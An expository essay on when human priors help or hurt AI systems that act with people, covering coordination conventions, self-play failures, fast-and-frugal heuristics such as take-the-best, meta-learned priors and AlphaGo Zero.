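# When human priors help or harm AI systems meant to act for people

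## Human priors, self-play and what it means to act for people

A human prior is an assumption, habit or piece of knowledge that an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes from people instead of finding it out by trial and error. Engineers may write it in by hand, the system may learn it from records of what people did, or a designer may build in a guess about how a human partner will behave. The main alternative is self-play, in which the system gets the rules of a task and a way of keeping score, then practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players of chess and Go. In simulation, it has also produced cars with driving conventions that *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) calls "alien", because they work well among the copies but clash with those of human drivers.

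When an AI system acts for people or with them, part of the result depends on what those people do, expect or want. A self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, an AI teammate in a game shares a score with a person, a building assistant tries to make what someone has in mind, and a chatbot answers in a language that people worked out among themselves. A program that plays chess against a champion has a simpler task because it only has to win.

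### Inductive bias and three kinds of human prior

Every learner needs something beyond its data to generalize. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 may expect 8 next, by doubling, or 7, by adding one, then two, then three. Both rules fit all three numbers, so choosing between them requires something else, such as a preference for doubling. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called such a preference a bias. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the examples already seen. It is now usually called an inductive bias, or prior, and neither term implies prejudice.

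Mitchell argued that a learner needs a bias because it cannot choose among the rules that agree with its examples, a set he called the version space, by using the examples alone. A rule that merely repeats the examples predicts nothing new. The review adds that at least one rule in the version space gets every new case wrong, so a learner with an unlucky bias can do as badly as a learner with none, or worse.

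Human priors are a narrower category than inductive biases, which also include preferences that aren't specific to humans, such as a preference for simple rules. Human priors reach a system by three routes.

Knowledge built in by hand is the most obvious kind of human prior. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, observed that a learning program typically gets its bias from "the skill and insights of experts", who decide in advance which solutions it will consider. The scoring system can also contain such knowledge. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a simulated car that earns points only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways, or on the wrong side of the road. To get natural, cautious driving from GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-taught driving system, its engineers tuned nine reward terms, each reflecting a human opinion about how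 a car should behave.

Engineers don't have to specify a habit if a system can learn it from records of human behaviour. But human data is harder to get than synthetic data. Cornelisse and colleagues report that a simulator on one consumer graphics card can generate between 300,000 and 20 million steps of synthetic experience per second, while human driving data still has to be collected in the real world. Records of human behaviour also include people's mistakes along with their skill.

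Another kind of prior is an assumption about how a human partner behaves. Laidlaw and Dragan made this explicit in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022). They started with a probability distribution over the ways a person might act, then narrowed it using the person's actions during a single episode. Their method predicted human behaviour about as well as imitation-based models, with far less data.

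More often the assumption goes unstated. Yu, Gao and colleagues, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found one in methods that use no human data. These methods build a pool of artificial partners by self-play, then train an agent to work with the whole pool. Every partner in the pool pursues the game's official score, so the method implicitly assumes that people will too. Plain self-play makes the stronger assumption that the partner will act just as the agent would. A system trained without human data can therefore still have a prior about humans, possibly a poor one.

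### Policies, copies and conventions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to take the bus nine times in ten when it rains and cycle the rest of the time. A reward is a number that scores what happens. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, and reinforcement learning is the process of finding that policy by trial and error. If the commuter's reward counts only minutes saved, arriving soaked does not lower it, so the best policy may be to cycle in the rain.

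Behavioural cloning (BC) does not use a reward. A program learns from records of human behaviour to predict what a person will do in a given situation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used BC to model people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. The clone combined different kinds of prior, since it learned from recorded games but through 64 features that the designers had picked by hand, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. When the researchers then trained another agent to cook alongside the clone, the clone became that agent's assumption about its partner.

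In self-play, the other players are copies of the learner. They improve as the learner does, so the practice stays challenging without anyone having to adjust the difficulty. A learner starts tabula rasa, or from a blank slate, when it begins with random behaviour and has the rules and the reward but no human examples. The slate is not completely blank, because the learner's design still favours some policies over others.

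A best response is the policy that earns the most given what the others are doing. If a friend always eats at Luigi's, the best response for someone who wants company is to eat there too. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. If both people call back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. Each would prefer that the other pay for the call, but would rather pay than not talk. There are two equilibria, "you call, I wait" and "I call, you wait", because in either case the two people would not get to talk if one of them alone did something different.

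When a game has several equilibria, players need a way to coordinate on one. David Lewis (1969) analysed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem that persists because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others conform. Cailin O'Connor's *Convention for One* (2026) gives greetings as a classic case. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works if the whole group does it. Lewis's full definition also requires that everyone know that everyone conforms, and know that everyone knows it. Researchers who train agents mostly use a less demanding definition. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), for example, treats a convention as one of the possible equilibria of a coordination game.

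### A rival's mistakes and a partner's mistakes

A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess or Go. Suppose self-play has settled on an equilibrium of such a game, with the agent playing policy π\* and the opponent playing ρ\*, and write u(π\*, ρ\*) for the agent's expected score. The opponent wants u as low as possible and cannot lower it by changing alone. So for any other policy ρ that the opponent might adopt,

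u(π\*, ρ) ≥ u(π\*, ρ\*).

If a human plays something other than ρ\*, the agent's score stays the same or rises. Game theorists call π\* a minimax policy because it makes the worst result an opponent can force as good as possible. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that self-play, if it converges, converges to an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax policies, so no opponent can exploit the finished agent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that such an agent does not lose on average to any opponent in a balanced game. Knowing how people play might help the agent punish their errors harder, but it doesn't need that knowledge to avoid being exploited. This guarantee applies to the fully converged policy, which an actual training run only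 approximates.

Now give both players the same reward. The partner wants u as high as possible, and the same equilibrium condition turns round:

u(π\*, ρ) ≤ u(π\*, ρ\*).

Whatever the partner does differently leaves the score unchanged or lowers it, and only the worst outcome in the game limits the fall.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small game trees, in which the AI agent chooses left or right and then the human chooses left or right. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst case. It goes right, expecting a reward of 3 because a sensible opponent would then go left. The human goes right by mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left, expecting the human to go right and earn them the best available outcome, a shared reward of 8. The human goes left by mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

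The agent in the cooperative tree reasons correctly from a false belief about the person. If the person errs with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + p, or 8 − 7p, on average. If the other branch guaranteed 4 (an invented figure), going left would be the worse choice once p passed 4/7. Self-play leads the agent to treat p as near zero, because a well-trained copy does not make that mistake. A human prior could help here, since a record of real people would give a better estimate of p, which might change the agent's first move. In the competitive tree, an agent aiming only for its guaranteed 3 can choose its move without knowing p.

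### Two good conventions that fail together

Shared tasks can also go wrong when nobody errs. Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. Each can keep to their own left or their own right, and they pass smoothly only if they choose alike. With 1 for a smooth pass and 0 for a bump, the payoffs are:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
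| **Agent keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, and the two are equally good. But a player who keeps left gets 0 when meeting one who keeps right, even though each follows a rule that earns the full score with a partner who shares it.

Real pedestrians play this game. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment*, pairs of people in Switzerland steered past each other in a virtual corridor and passed on the right in more than 95% of trials. In a physical corridor in France, 81% of subjects had done so. Pedestrians in Japan keep left, as the measurements in *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model* confirm. If 95 in every 100 people an agent meets keep right, an agent that keeps right scores 0.95 on average and one that keeps left scores 0.05. Either would score 1 with its own copies, so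 it could not learn from self-play which side to keep to. An agent that tossed a coin each time would average a consistent but mediocre 0.5 with everyone, in both Zurich and Tokyo.

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced the same failure with trained agents. In their traffic game, ten agents find their way to goals on a grid. Across repeated training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, one for each side of the road. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards among agents from a run that had settled on the other side. A few recorded actions from the group that an agent was about to join were enough to steer its training towards that group's side, but not enough for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. The recordings only had to identify the group's convention, because the agent learned the rest through self-play. The group in this experiment contained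 only trained agents, but recordings of human drivers could in principle do the same job.

In a zero-sum game, an agent loses nothing if its opponent plays a different equilibrium. Let v be the agent's score when both play the same one. If the agent plays its half of one equilibrium and the opponent plays its half of another, the agent gets at least v, because its own policy guarantees that much, and at most v, because the opponent's policy prevents it from getting more. Bakhtin and colleagues stress that in cooperative games, self-play alone does not guarantee good play with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. Their clearest example is that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

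The two failures call for somewhat different remedies. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the people an agent will join already play some equilibrium, so the agent only has to identify it. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption because people make mistakes, and instead train the agent to respond to a model of human behavior that includes those mistakes.

How much harm either failure does in practice is an empirical question. Teams of humans and AI agents had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suggested that this may have been due more to the agents' individual skill than to coordination with the humans. They also found a smaller loss in performance with real people than with simulated ones, and guessed that people learn an odd partner's habits and work around them. Many tasks are also neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative.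 A driver, for example, has a private goal of reaching a destination but needs everyone else's cooperation to get there safely.

### Three yardsticks

Claims that a human prior "works" can mean at least three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

Strength is the score a policy earns at the task, against opponents or alongside its own copies. Accuracy in predicting people is the probability a policy gives to the action a person took. Joint results are what a system and real people achieve together, measured in points, collisions or finished jobs. Live trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the people with a human proxy, meaning a model or a recording of human behaviour. A proxy can give misleading results. For example, when Cornelisse and colleagues test a simulated car among replayed human traffic, the recorded cars cannot brake for it and sometimes hit it from behind,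 so the researchers separately count the collisions their own car caused.

A system that does better on one measure can do worse on another. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared self-trained agents with people from an online playing community at the cooperative card game Hanabi. Their most advanced agent averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games, but the people got more unspoken meaning out of their hints. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents scored very well with themselves but predicted human moves poorly, and did worse with 60 human volunteers than an agent trained on a human model.

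An AI partner can raise a team's score even if nobody would choose to work with it again. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) argue that research on human–AI teams often puts objective performance first, and they study how much people want to control what an AI partner does.

A single prior can score well on one measure and badly on another. In the corridor, a habit of keeping right adds nothing to an agent's strength, since it would score 1 with copies of itself whichever side they all kept to, but the habit improves both its predictions of Swiss pedestrians and its chances of getting past them. Behavioural cloning brings prediction and strength into conflict. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, clones play worse than the people they imitate. Part of the conflict is inherent, because predicting a weak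 player well requires expecting blunders that a good player has to avoid.

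## Guessing which city is larger: when a simple human rule beats a flexible model

People often base a decision on one good reason and ignore everything else they know. In some settings this gives better predictions than weighing all the evidence, even though it looks like a bad habit by the standards of statistics and a designer might want to keep it out of an AI system. Psychologists who study ecological rationality try to identify those settings. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, ecologically rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it. On this view, the same rule can suit one environment and fail in another.

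The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people usually satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough, like a driver who pulls into the first adequate gap in traffic. He compared human behaviour to the work of a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the task as the other.

### Hamburg or Cologne?

The best-known test of ecological rationality is a quiz question about which of two cities is larger. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) asked how someone could answer it for Hamburg and Cologne without knowing their populations. That person may know cues, which are related facts that suggest the answer but don't guarantee it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recorded nine yes-or-no cues for all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They then calculated each cue's validity,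 which is how often a city with the feature is larger than a city without it. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
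| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

Take-the-best is a rule for answering with as few cues as possible. It works like this:

1. If only one of the two names is familiar, choose that city. If neither is, guess. Most people have heard of both Hamburg and Cologne, so they go on.
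2. Look up the most valid cue. Neither city is the national capital, so this cue does not separate them.
3. Move down the list until a cue does. Both cities have held an exposition, have a top-league team and lie on the Intercity line. The fifth cue separates them, because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not.
4. Stop there and choose the city with the feature, Hamburg.

Hamburg is the right answer, since it had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne had about 950,000. A person following the rule stops before considering the licence plates, which would suggest Cologne.

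Tallying, another shortcut, uses all the cues but treats them as equally important, so the city with more "yes" entries wins. Here both cities have five, and the person has to guess. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue its own weight. It fits the weights jointly, allowing for overlap between cues, so that the weighted sums come as close as possible to the known populations.

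Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best as a model of how people think, but in this study they assumed that people use it and tested only how accurate it is. Their strongest behavioural evidence was for the first step. In earlier experiments, participants chose the city they recognized in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, even after researchers had taught them facts suggesting that the other city was larger. People also have to supply knowledge before anyone can apply the rule, since someone must think of football teams as a cue and know whether having a team suggests a larger or smaller city.

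The two psychologists simulated people who recognized anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew varying shares of the cues. Averaged over these levels of knowledge, take-the-best answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best stopped at one reason yet was about as accurate as the other methods, and it used an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible pieces of information per question. But regression had set its weights using the true populations of the same cities, so this was a test of fitting and did not show whether stopping at one reason predicts better.

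The simulation also produced a less-is-more effect, in which extra knowledge lowers the score. Suppose someone recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, exactly one name is familiar. A survey of 26 Chicago undergraduates had found that the familiar city was the larger one about 80% of the time. With guesses for the remaining pairs, the person's expected score is

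0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else can only guess, and scores 50%. Partial ignorance helps because people hear about large cities more often than small ones. Two of the competing methods scored only about 62% because they let negative facts count against a familiar city. Most cities lack most of the nine features, so these methods often favoured a city that the simulated person had never heard of.

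### Known cases and new cases

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran a fairer comparison on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from house prices and high-school dropout rates to how long mammals sleep. They used cross-validation, which means setting up each method on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that, on average, regression fitted the known cases better than tallying did, but predicted new ones less accurately than either tallying or take-the-best. Todd and Gigerenzer report that take-the-best was the most accurate on new cases, by at least two percentage points. It looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

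Two points is a modest lead, but when the researchers asked audiences at their talks to guess the outcome, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

A similar rule has worked in medicine. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a procedure by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues for sorting heart attack patients into high and low risk. A doctor asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a rapid heart rhythm, and sometimes only the first. The procedure classified patients more accurately than some standard statistical methods, which used up to 19 variables.

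Rules like these are simple to use but can be hard to construct. Ranking the nine city cues by validity from complete data means checking each cue on all 3,403 pairs of cities, a total of 30,627 comparisons. A person at a quiz instead relies on a rough sense of which facts matter, picked up from experience or from other people.

### Bias, variance and noise

Disregarding information can improve predictions because a method can go wrong in more than one way. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) set out the standard breakdown:

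expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

If a method is trained on many different samples of data from the same source, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the correct value. Its variance measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Suppose two forecasters want to estimate the average of some quantity, and single observations scatter around that average with a variance of 4. The first forecaster ignores the data and always gives the same guess, which happens to be off by 0.5. Her bias squared is 0.25 and her variance is zero, so her squared error is 0.25. The second forecaster reports the mean of n observations. His bias is zero, but his estimate depends on which observations he happened to get, and its variance is 4/n. The two do equally well when

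4/n = 0.25, that is, when n = 16.

The fixed guess is more accurate than the mean with fewer than 16 observations and less accurate with more than 16. If the task were to predict the next observation instead, noise would add 4 to the error of both, so the crossover would stay at 16.

Regression resembles the second forecaster. It has to estimate a weight for every cue, and in a small sample, chance patterns can push a weight far from its proper value or give it the wrong sign, which statisticians call overfitting. Take-the-best needs only the order of the cues and the direction each one points, and tallying needs only the directions. Both rules are biased, since real cues rarely matter equally and later cues are rarely worthless, but their predictions change less from sample to sample than regression's.

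Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found such a crossover when they reanalysed one of the 20 data sets. The task was to say which of two houses had sold for more, using ten cues such as living space and number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted new pairs better than regression after training on 20 pairs of houses, but regression did better after training on 100 pairs.

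### Matching the rule to the environment

Take-the-best's accuracy depends on the cues' weights as well as the amount of data. It does well when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours one city, the other three cannot overturn it, because their weights add up to only 7. The same holds further down the list, so a full weighted sum always picks the same city as the first cue that separates the two. If three cues instead deserve equal weight, take-the-best can go wrong. When the first favours Hamburg and the other two favour Cologne, it picks Hamburg, whereas tallying correctly picks Cologne.

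Correlated cues help both shortcuts. If cities with a football team nearly always have a rail link too, checking the second cue after the first adds little, and so does estimating a separate weight for each. But take-the-best does not depend on this. It matched regression on the German cities even though their cues were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite conditions for tallying that Einhorn and Hogarth worked out in 1975. Tallying tends to succeed when the cues together explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues overlap. Predictions about people and societies often meet these conditions.

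The recognition step works for cities because larger cities tend to be more famous, but a small town can become famous for a disaster, and the step then wrongly picks it over a larger place the person has not heard of. Gigerenzer and Goldstein advise dropping the step wherever recognition does not predict the answer. To follow that advice, a person or a designer must already know something about the environment that take-the-best cannot provide.

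### Are rules of thumb just strong priors?

Parpart and colleagues agree that simple rules can beat regression but reject the usual explanation. They argue that these rules do well because they contain useful prior assumptions, and that discarding information is never the best way to use such assumptions.

Their argument starts from ridge regression, a variant of regression that discourages large weights. It chooses the list of weights w that minimizes

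‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

X holds the cues and y the outcomes, so the first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data. The second term penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior belief that the weights are probably close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

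Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known in advance. They then proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach one. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which option gets the higher total, so the model treats every cue equally, which is tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses information about the overlap between cues, turns into take-the-best in the same way. Each shortcut is therefore at one end of a range of prior strengths, with regression at the other.

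The researchers tried many points on this scale with the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and for every size of training sample.

The two forecasters show why a compromise can beat both extremes. Suppose they average their answers, giving a share s to the fixed guess and the rest to the mean. The squared error of the mixture is 0.25s² + (4/n)(1 − s)². With the best choice of s, the errors are:

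| Observations | Fixed guess | Mean of the data | Best mixture | Share given to the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 20% |

The mixture is always at least slightly better, and at the crossover it halves the error. But finding the best share requires knowing that the guess is off by 0.5, and a forecaster who also knew the direction of that error would correct the guess instead. Similarly, a better intermediate setting existed for each of the 20 data sets, but someone with a new problem has to choose the setting before seeing the answers. Designers of game-playing agents face the same choice when they set λ, the weight of a penalty for departing from imitated human play.

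Another of their results suggests that much of the shortcuts' advantage came from the directions of the cues. In the 1999 contest, both tallying and regression had to learn from the training data whether each cue predicted a higher or lower value. When Parpart and colleagues supplied the directions in advance, regression did better than tallying. A little human knowledge, such as that more bedrooms usually mean a higher price, was enough to prevent regression's worst mistakes.

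This conflicts with Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that, where less is more, minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no extra effort. Drawing on Gigerenzer's later work, Fu and Sridharan (2026) object in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* that the Bayesian analysis covers only a few basic heuristics in simple problems, and assumes that the possible states and outcomes are known. Ecological rationality, as they understand it, is meant for open-ended situations where nobody can list the possibilities, and where probabilities may mean little. They also say that treating heuristics as priors gives no insight into how people reach their decisions.

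The last objection is partly fair, and Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses the shortcuts or something closer to the intermediate models. The complaint about simple problems is less convincing, because the same 20 data sets had supplied the main evidence that simple rules beat regression. At least on those problems, a softer version of the rule did better than the original. The case for simple rules is stronger where nobody has the data or time to tune a prior.

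### Heuristics as errors

Heuristics have a worse reputation elsewhere in psychology. Starting in the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments in which people's shortcuts led them to break the rules of logic or probability. In the most famous experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The combination can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that this research, though influential and useful, left the impression that heuristics are always second best and that more information and more thought would always help.

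Kahneman and Tversky mostly asked whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with the laws of probability, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues ask how often a judgment is correct about the world. A rule can fail the first test and still do well on the second. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tried a version of take-the-best, called the Minimalist, that picks cues in random order. It can contradict itself by ranking city A above B, B above C and C above A. Yet it answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, about one percentage point less than the best methods. This shows that an inconsistent rule can be nearly as accurate as the best methods, though it does not make people's usual answer to the Linda problem right.

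In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer challenges the argument that people's biases are so persistent and harmful that governments should "nudge" them towards better choices. Designers of AI assistants face a similar decision when a user relies on a shortcut. If the shortcut suits the user's circumstances, the assistant should probably learn it, but if it's a plain error, the assistant should help the user avoid it.

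### Learning the priors instead of writing them

Gigerenzer's group designed its rules by hand, one kind of task at a time. More recent work tries to find suitable strategies automatically by training a system on the kinds of problems people face.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used Claude 2, an early Anthropic language model, to generate those problems. They asked it to invent everyday prediction tasks, such as estimating body weight from calorie intake, and then to supply plausible numbers for each. They collected about 10,000 tasks in which one quantity depends on another, about 10,000 that involve sorting things into categories, and three sets of about 7,000 that involve choosing between two options. About 75% of the relationships in the first group were straight lines, mostly rising, which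 matches what people tend to expect.

The researchers then trained neural networks on these tasks by meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network is trained on thousands of small problems until it can learn a new one from a few examples, without further changes to its internal settings. The researchers called the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI) and compared it with human behaviour in 15 experiments.

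In one set of experiments, people drew the curve they thought lay behind a scatter of points. ERMI came closer to their drawings than a similar network trained on a prior that researchers wrote by hand. Its average squared error was 0.017 against 0.026 within the range of the points, and 0.022 against 0.042 beyond it.

The experiments on choosing between two options used data from *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022), which varied what participants knew about the cues. People who knew which cues mattered most, but not which way they pointed, tended to decide on a single reason, as in take-the-best. Those who knew only the directions weighted the cues equally, as in tallying, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination. ERMI showed the same pattern after training on matching tasks. On a scale where zero means equal weights and higher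 numbers mean that a few cues dominate, it scored 0.34 when only the cues' importance was known, 0.07 when only their directions were known and 0.18 when neither was.

The network with the hand-written prior switched strategies in the same way, so tasks from a language model weren't needed to produce that pattern. But those tasks did help predict individual decisions. In the two experiments where participants got no hints about the cues, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 73% and 63% of people. Its lead was much smaller in one of the categorization experiments, where it was the best model for an estimated 43% of people, against 41% for an older model.

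These results show how well ERMI predicts people, not whether it helps them decide well. It is also unclear exactly what the network learned. Jagadish and colleagues checked that the invented tasks resembled real data sets, but the language model that generated them learned from human writing, so the tasks may reflect people's assumptions about the world as well as the world itself.

### An assistant that learns one person's habits

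Fu and Sridharan applied ecological rationality to an assistant that acts for people in a simulated home with four rooms and 66 objects. The assistant has to work out what a person means by a vague request such as "put that fruit on the table".

The assistant first uses logical rules to discard objects that make no sense, such as an orange that is already on the table. It then scores each remaining object on how well it fits the current activity, how recently the person referred to it, and how well it matches the person's habits. It weights the three scores differently and adds them, which is a variant of tallying. If the top object leads the runner-up by less than 25%, the assistant can ask the person what they meant.

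In one example, a user who has just had a book put on the table says "Could you switch on ...", and the rest is inaudible. Of the three candidates, the lamp scores 0.42, the television 0.24 and the microwave 0.19, because this user has often wanted a light after handling reading material. The assistant switches on the lamp without asking. It stores habits by the features that objects share, so it can also apply what it learned from books and lamps to newspapers and chandeliers.

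For the test, five people described their household routines, and the researchers turned these into ten sessions of 16 commands per person. They rewrote every command after the first in each session at four levels of vagueness, which gave 3,000 requests. The assistant learned from nine of a person's sessions and was tested on the tenth. When it always had to choose, it picked the right object 62.7% of the time. GPT-5.1, now an older OpenAI model, was right 30.9% of the time with the same history, and 35.9% when the logical rules narrowed the options first. When the systems could ask questions, the assistant asked in 26.6% of cases and GPT-5.1 in about 46%.

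The comparison favours the assistant in some ways. The researchers wrote the sessions so that each person's habits were consistent and differed from everyone else's, which suits a system built to detect habits. The system as a whole is also complex, drawing on 3,983 object features and 2,508 combinations of them. The result is better evidence for modelling the user well than for simplicity.

A further test showed that the assistant predicted people less accurately from someone else's history than from no history. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% with no personal history and to 16.0% when the researchers gave it another person's history.

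### When the environment is other people

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Gigerenzer led a research centre, describe social rationality as a form of ecological rationality in which the environment consists of other people. A good prior for an agent that works with people therefore has to fit both those people and the physical task. For example, the habit of passing on the right works in a Swiss corridor but fails in a Japanese one, even if the corridors are identical.

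Unlike city populations, people also react to the system making the guesses. A pedestrian who sees a robot step to one side may change course, and someone whose assistant keeps fetching the wrong cup will start giving clearer instructions. A record of how people behaved with one partner may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave with another.

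## Go: what was gained and lost by learning without human games

A Go player can win without knowing anything about the opponent's habits, which makes the game a good test of the harm human priors can do. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, with no hidden information or chance, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

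AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional, was built by Google's AI company DeepMind. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A program that starts from human games can therefore go beyond them, but it might still have done better without them.

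### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), tested this with AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, takes in a board position. It gives a probability p for each move and a value v, between −1 and +1, that estimates who will win.
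2. Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search.
3. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations went through each option. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to the search's choices and v closer to the actual result.
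5. The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates the program's own search instead of people. If π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces

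(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights, much like the one in ridge regression.

The search can overrule the network. Each simulation starts with the move that has the highest total of

Q + k × P × √(all simulations so far) / (1 + simulations through this move).

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the network's probability for it, and k sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are two moves, A with P = 0.9 and B with P = 0.1. After 80 simulations through A and 20 through B, A's average is 0.1 and B's is 0.3. With k = 1, A's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 10/81, or about 0.21, and B's is 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.35, so the search tries B again. If B keeps its lead, it will get most of the simulations, and training will raise the network's probability for B. P is a prior that AlphaGo learned first from human games and AlphaGo Zero learned only from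 its own games.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. It later rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and then came to prefer variations nobody had known. It mastered ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these zigzag chases early.

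### What the human games were worth

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human moves from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network. But AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on the imitating network within its first 24 hours of training. Later researchers improved predictions of human Go moves with a search that stays close to imitated play.

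The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the imitator. These figures come from a table in Silver and colleagues' paper, though the main text states the opposite. The imitator's training gave little weight to predicting winners, which may explain part of the gap. The imitator also learned from amateur games, so the experiment does not show how well a program could do by imitating only the best players.

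After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Human data did less harm than that score suggests, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the researchers trained several designs on the same games, two changes to the network's structure each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

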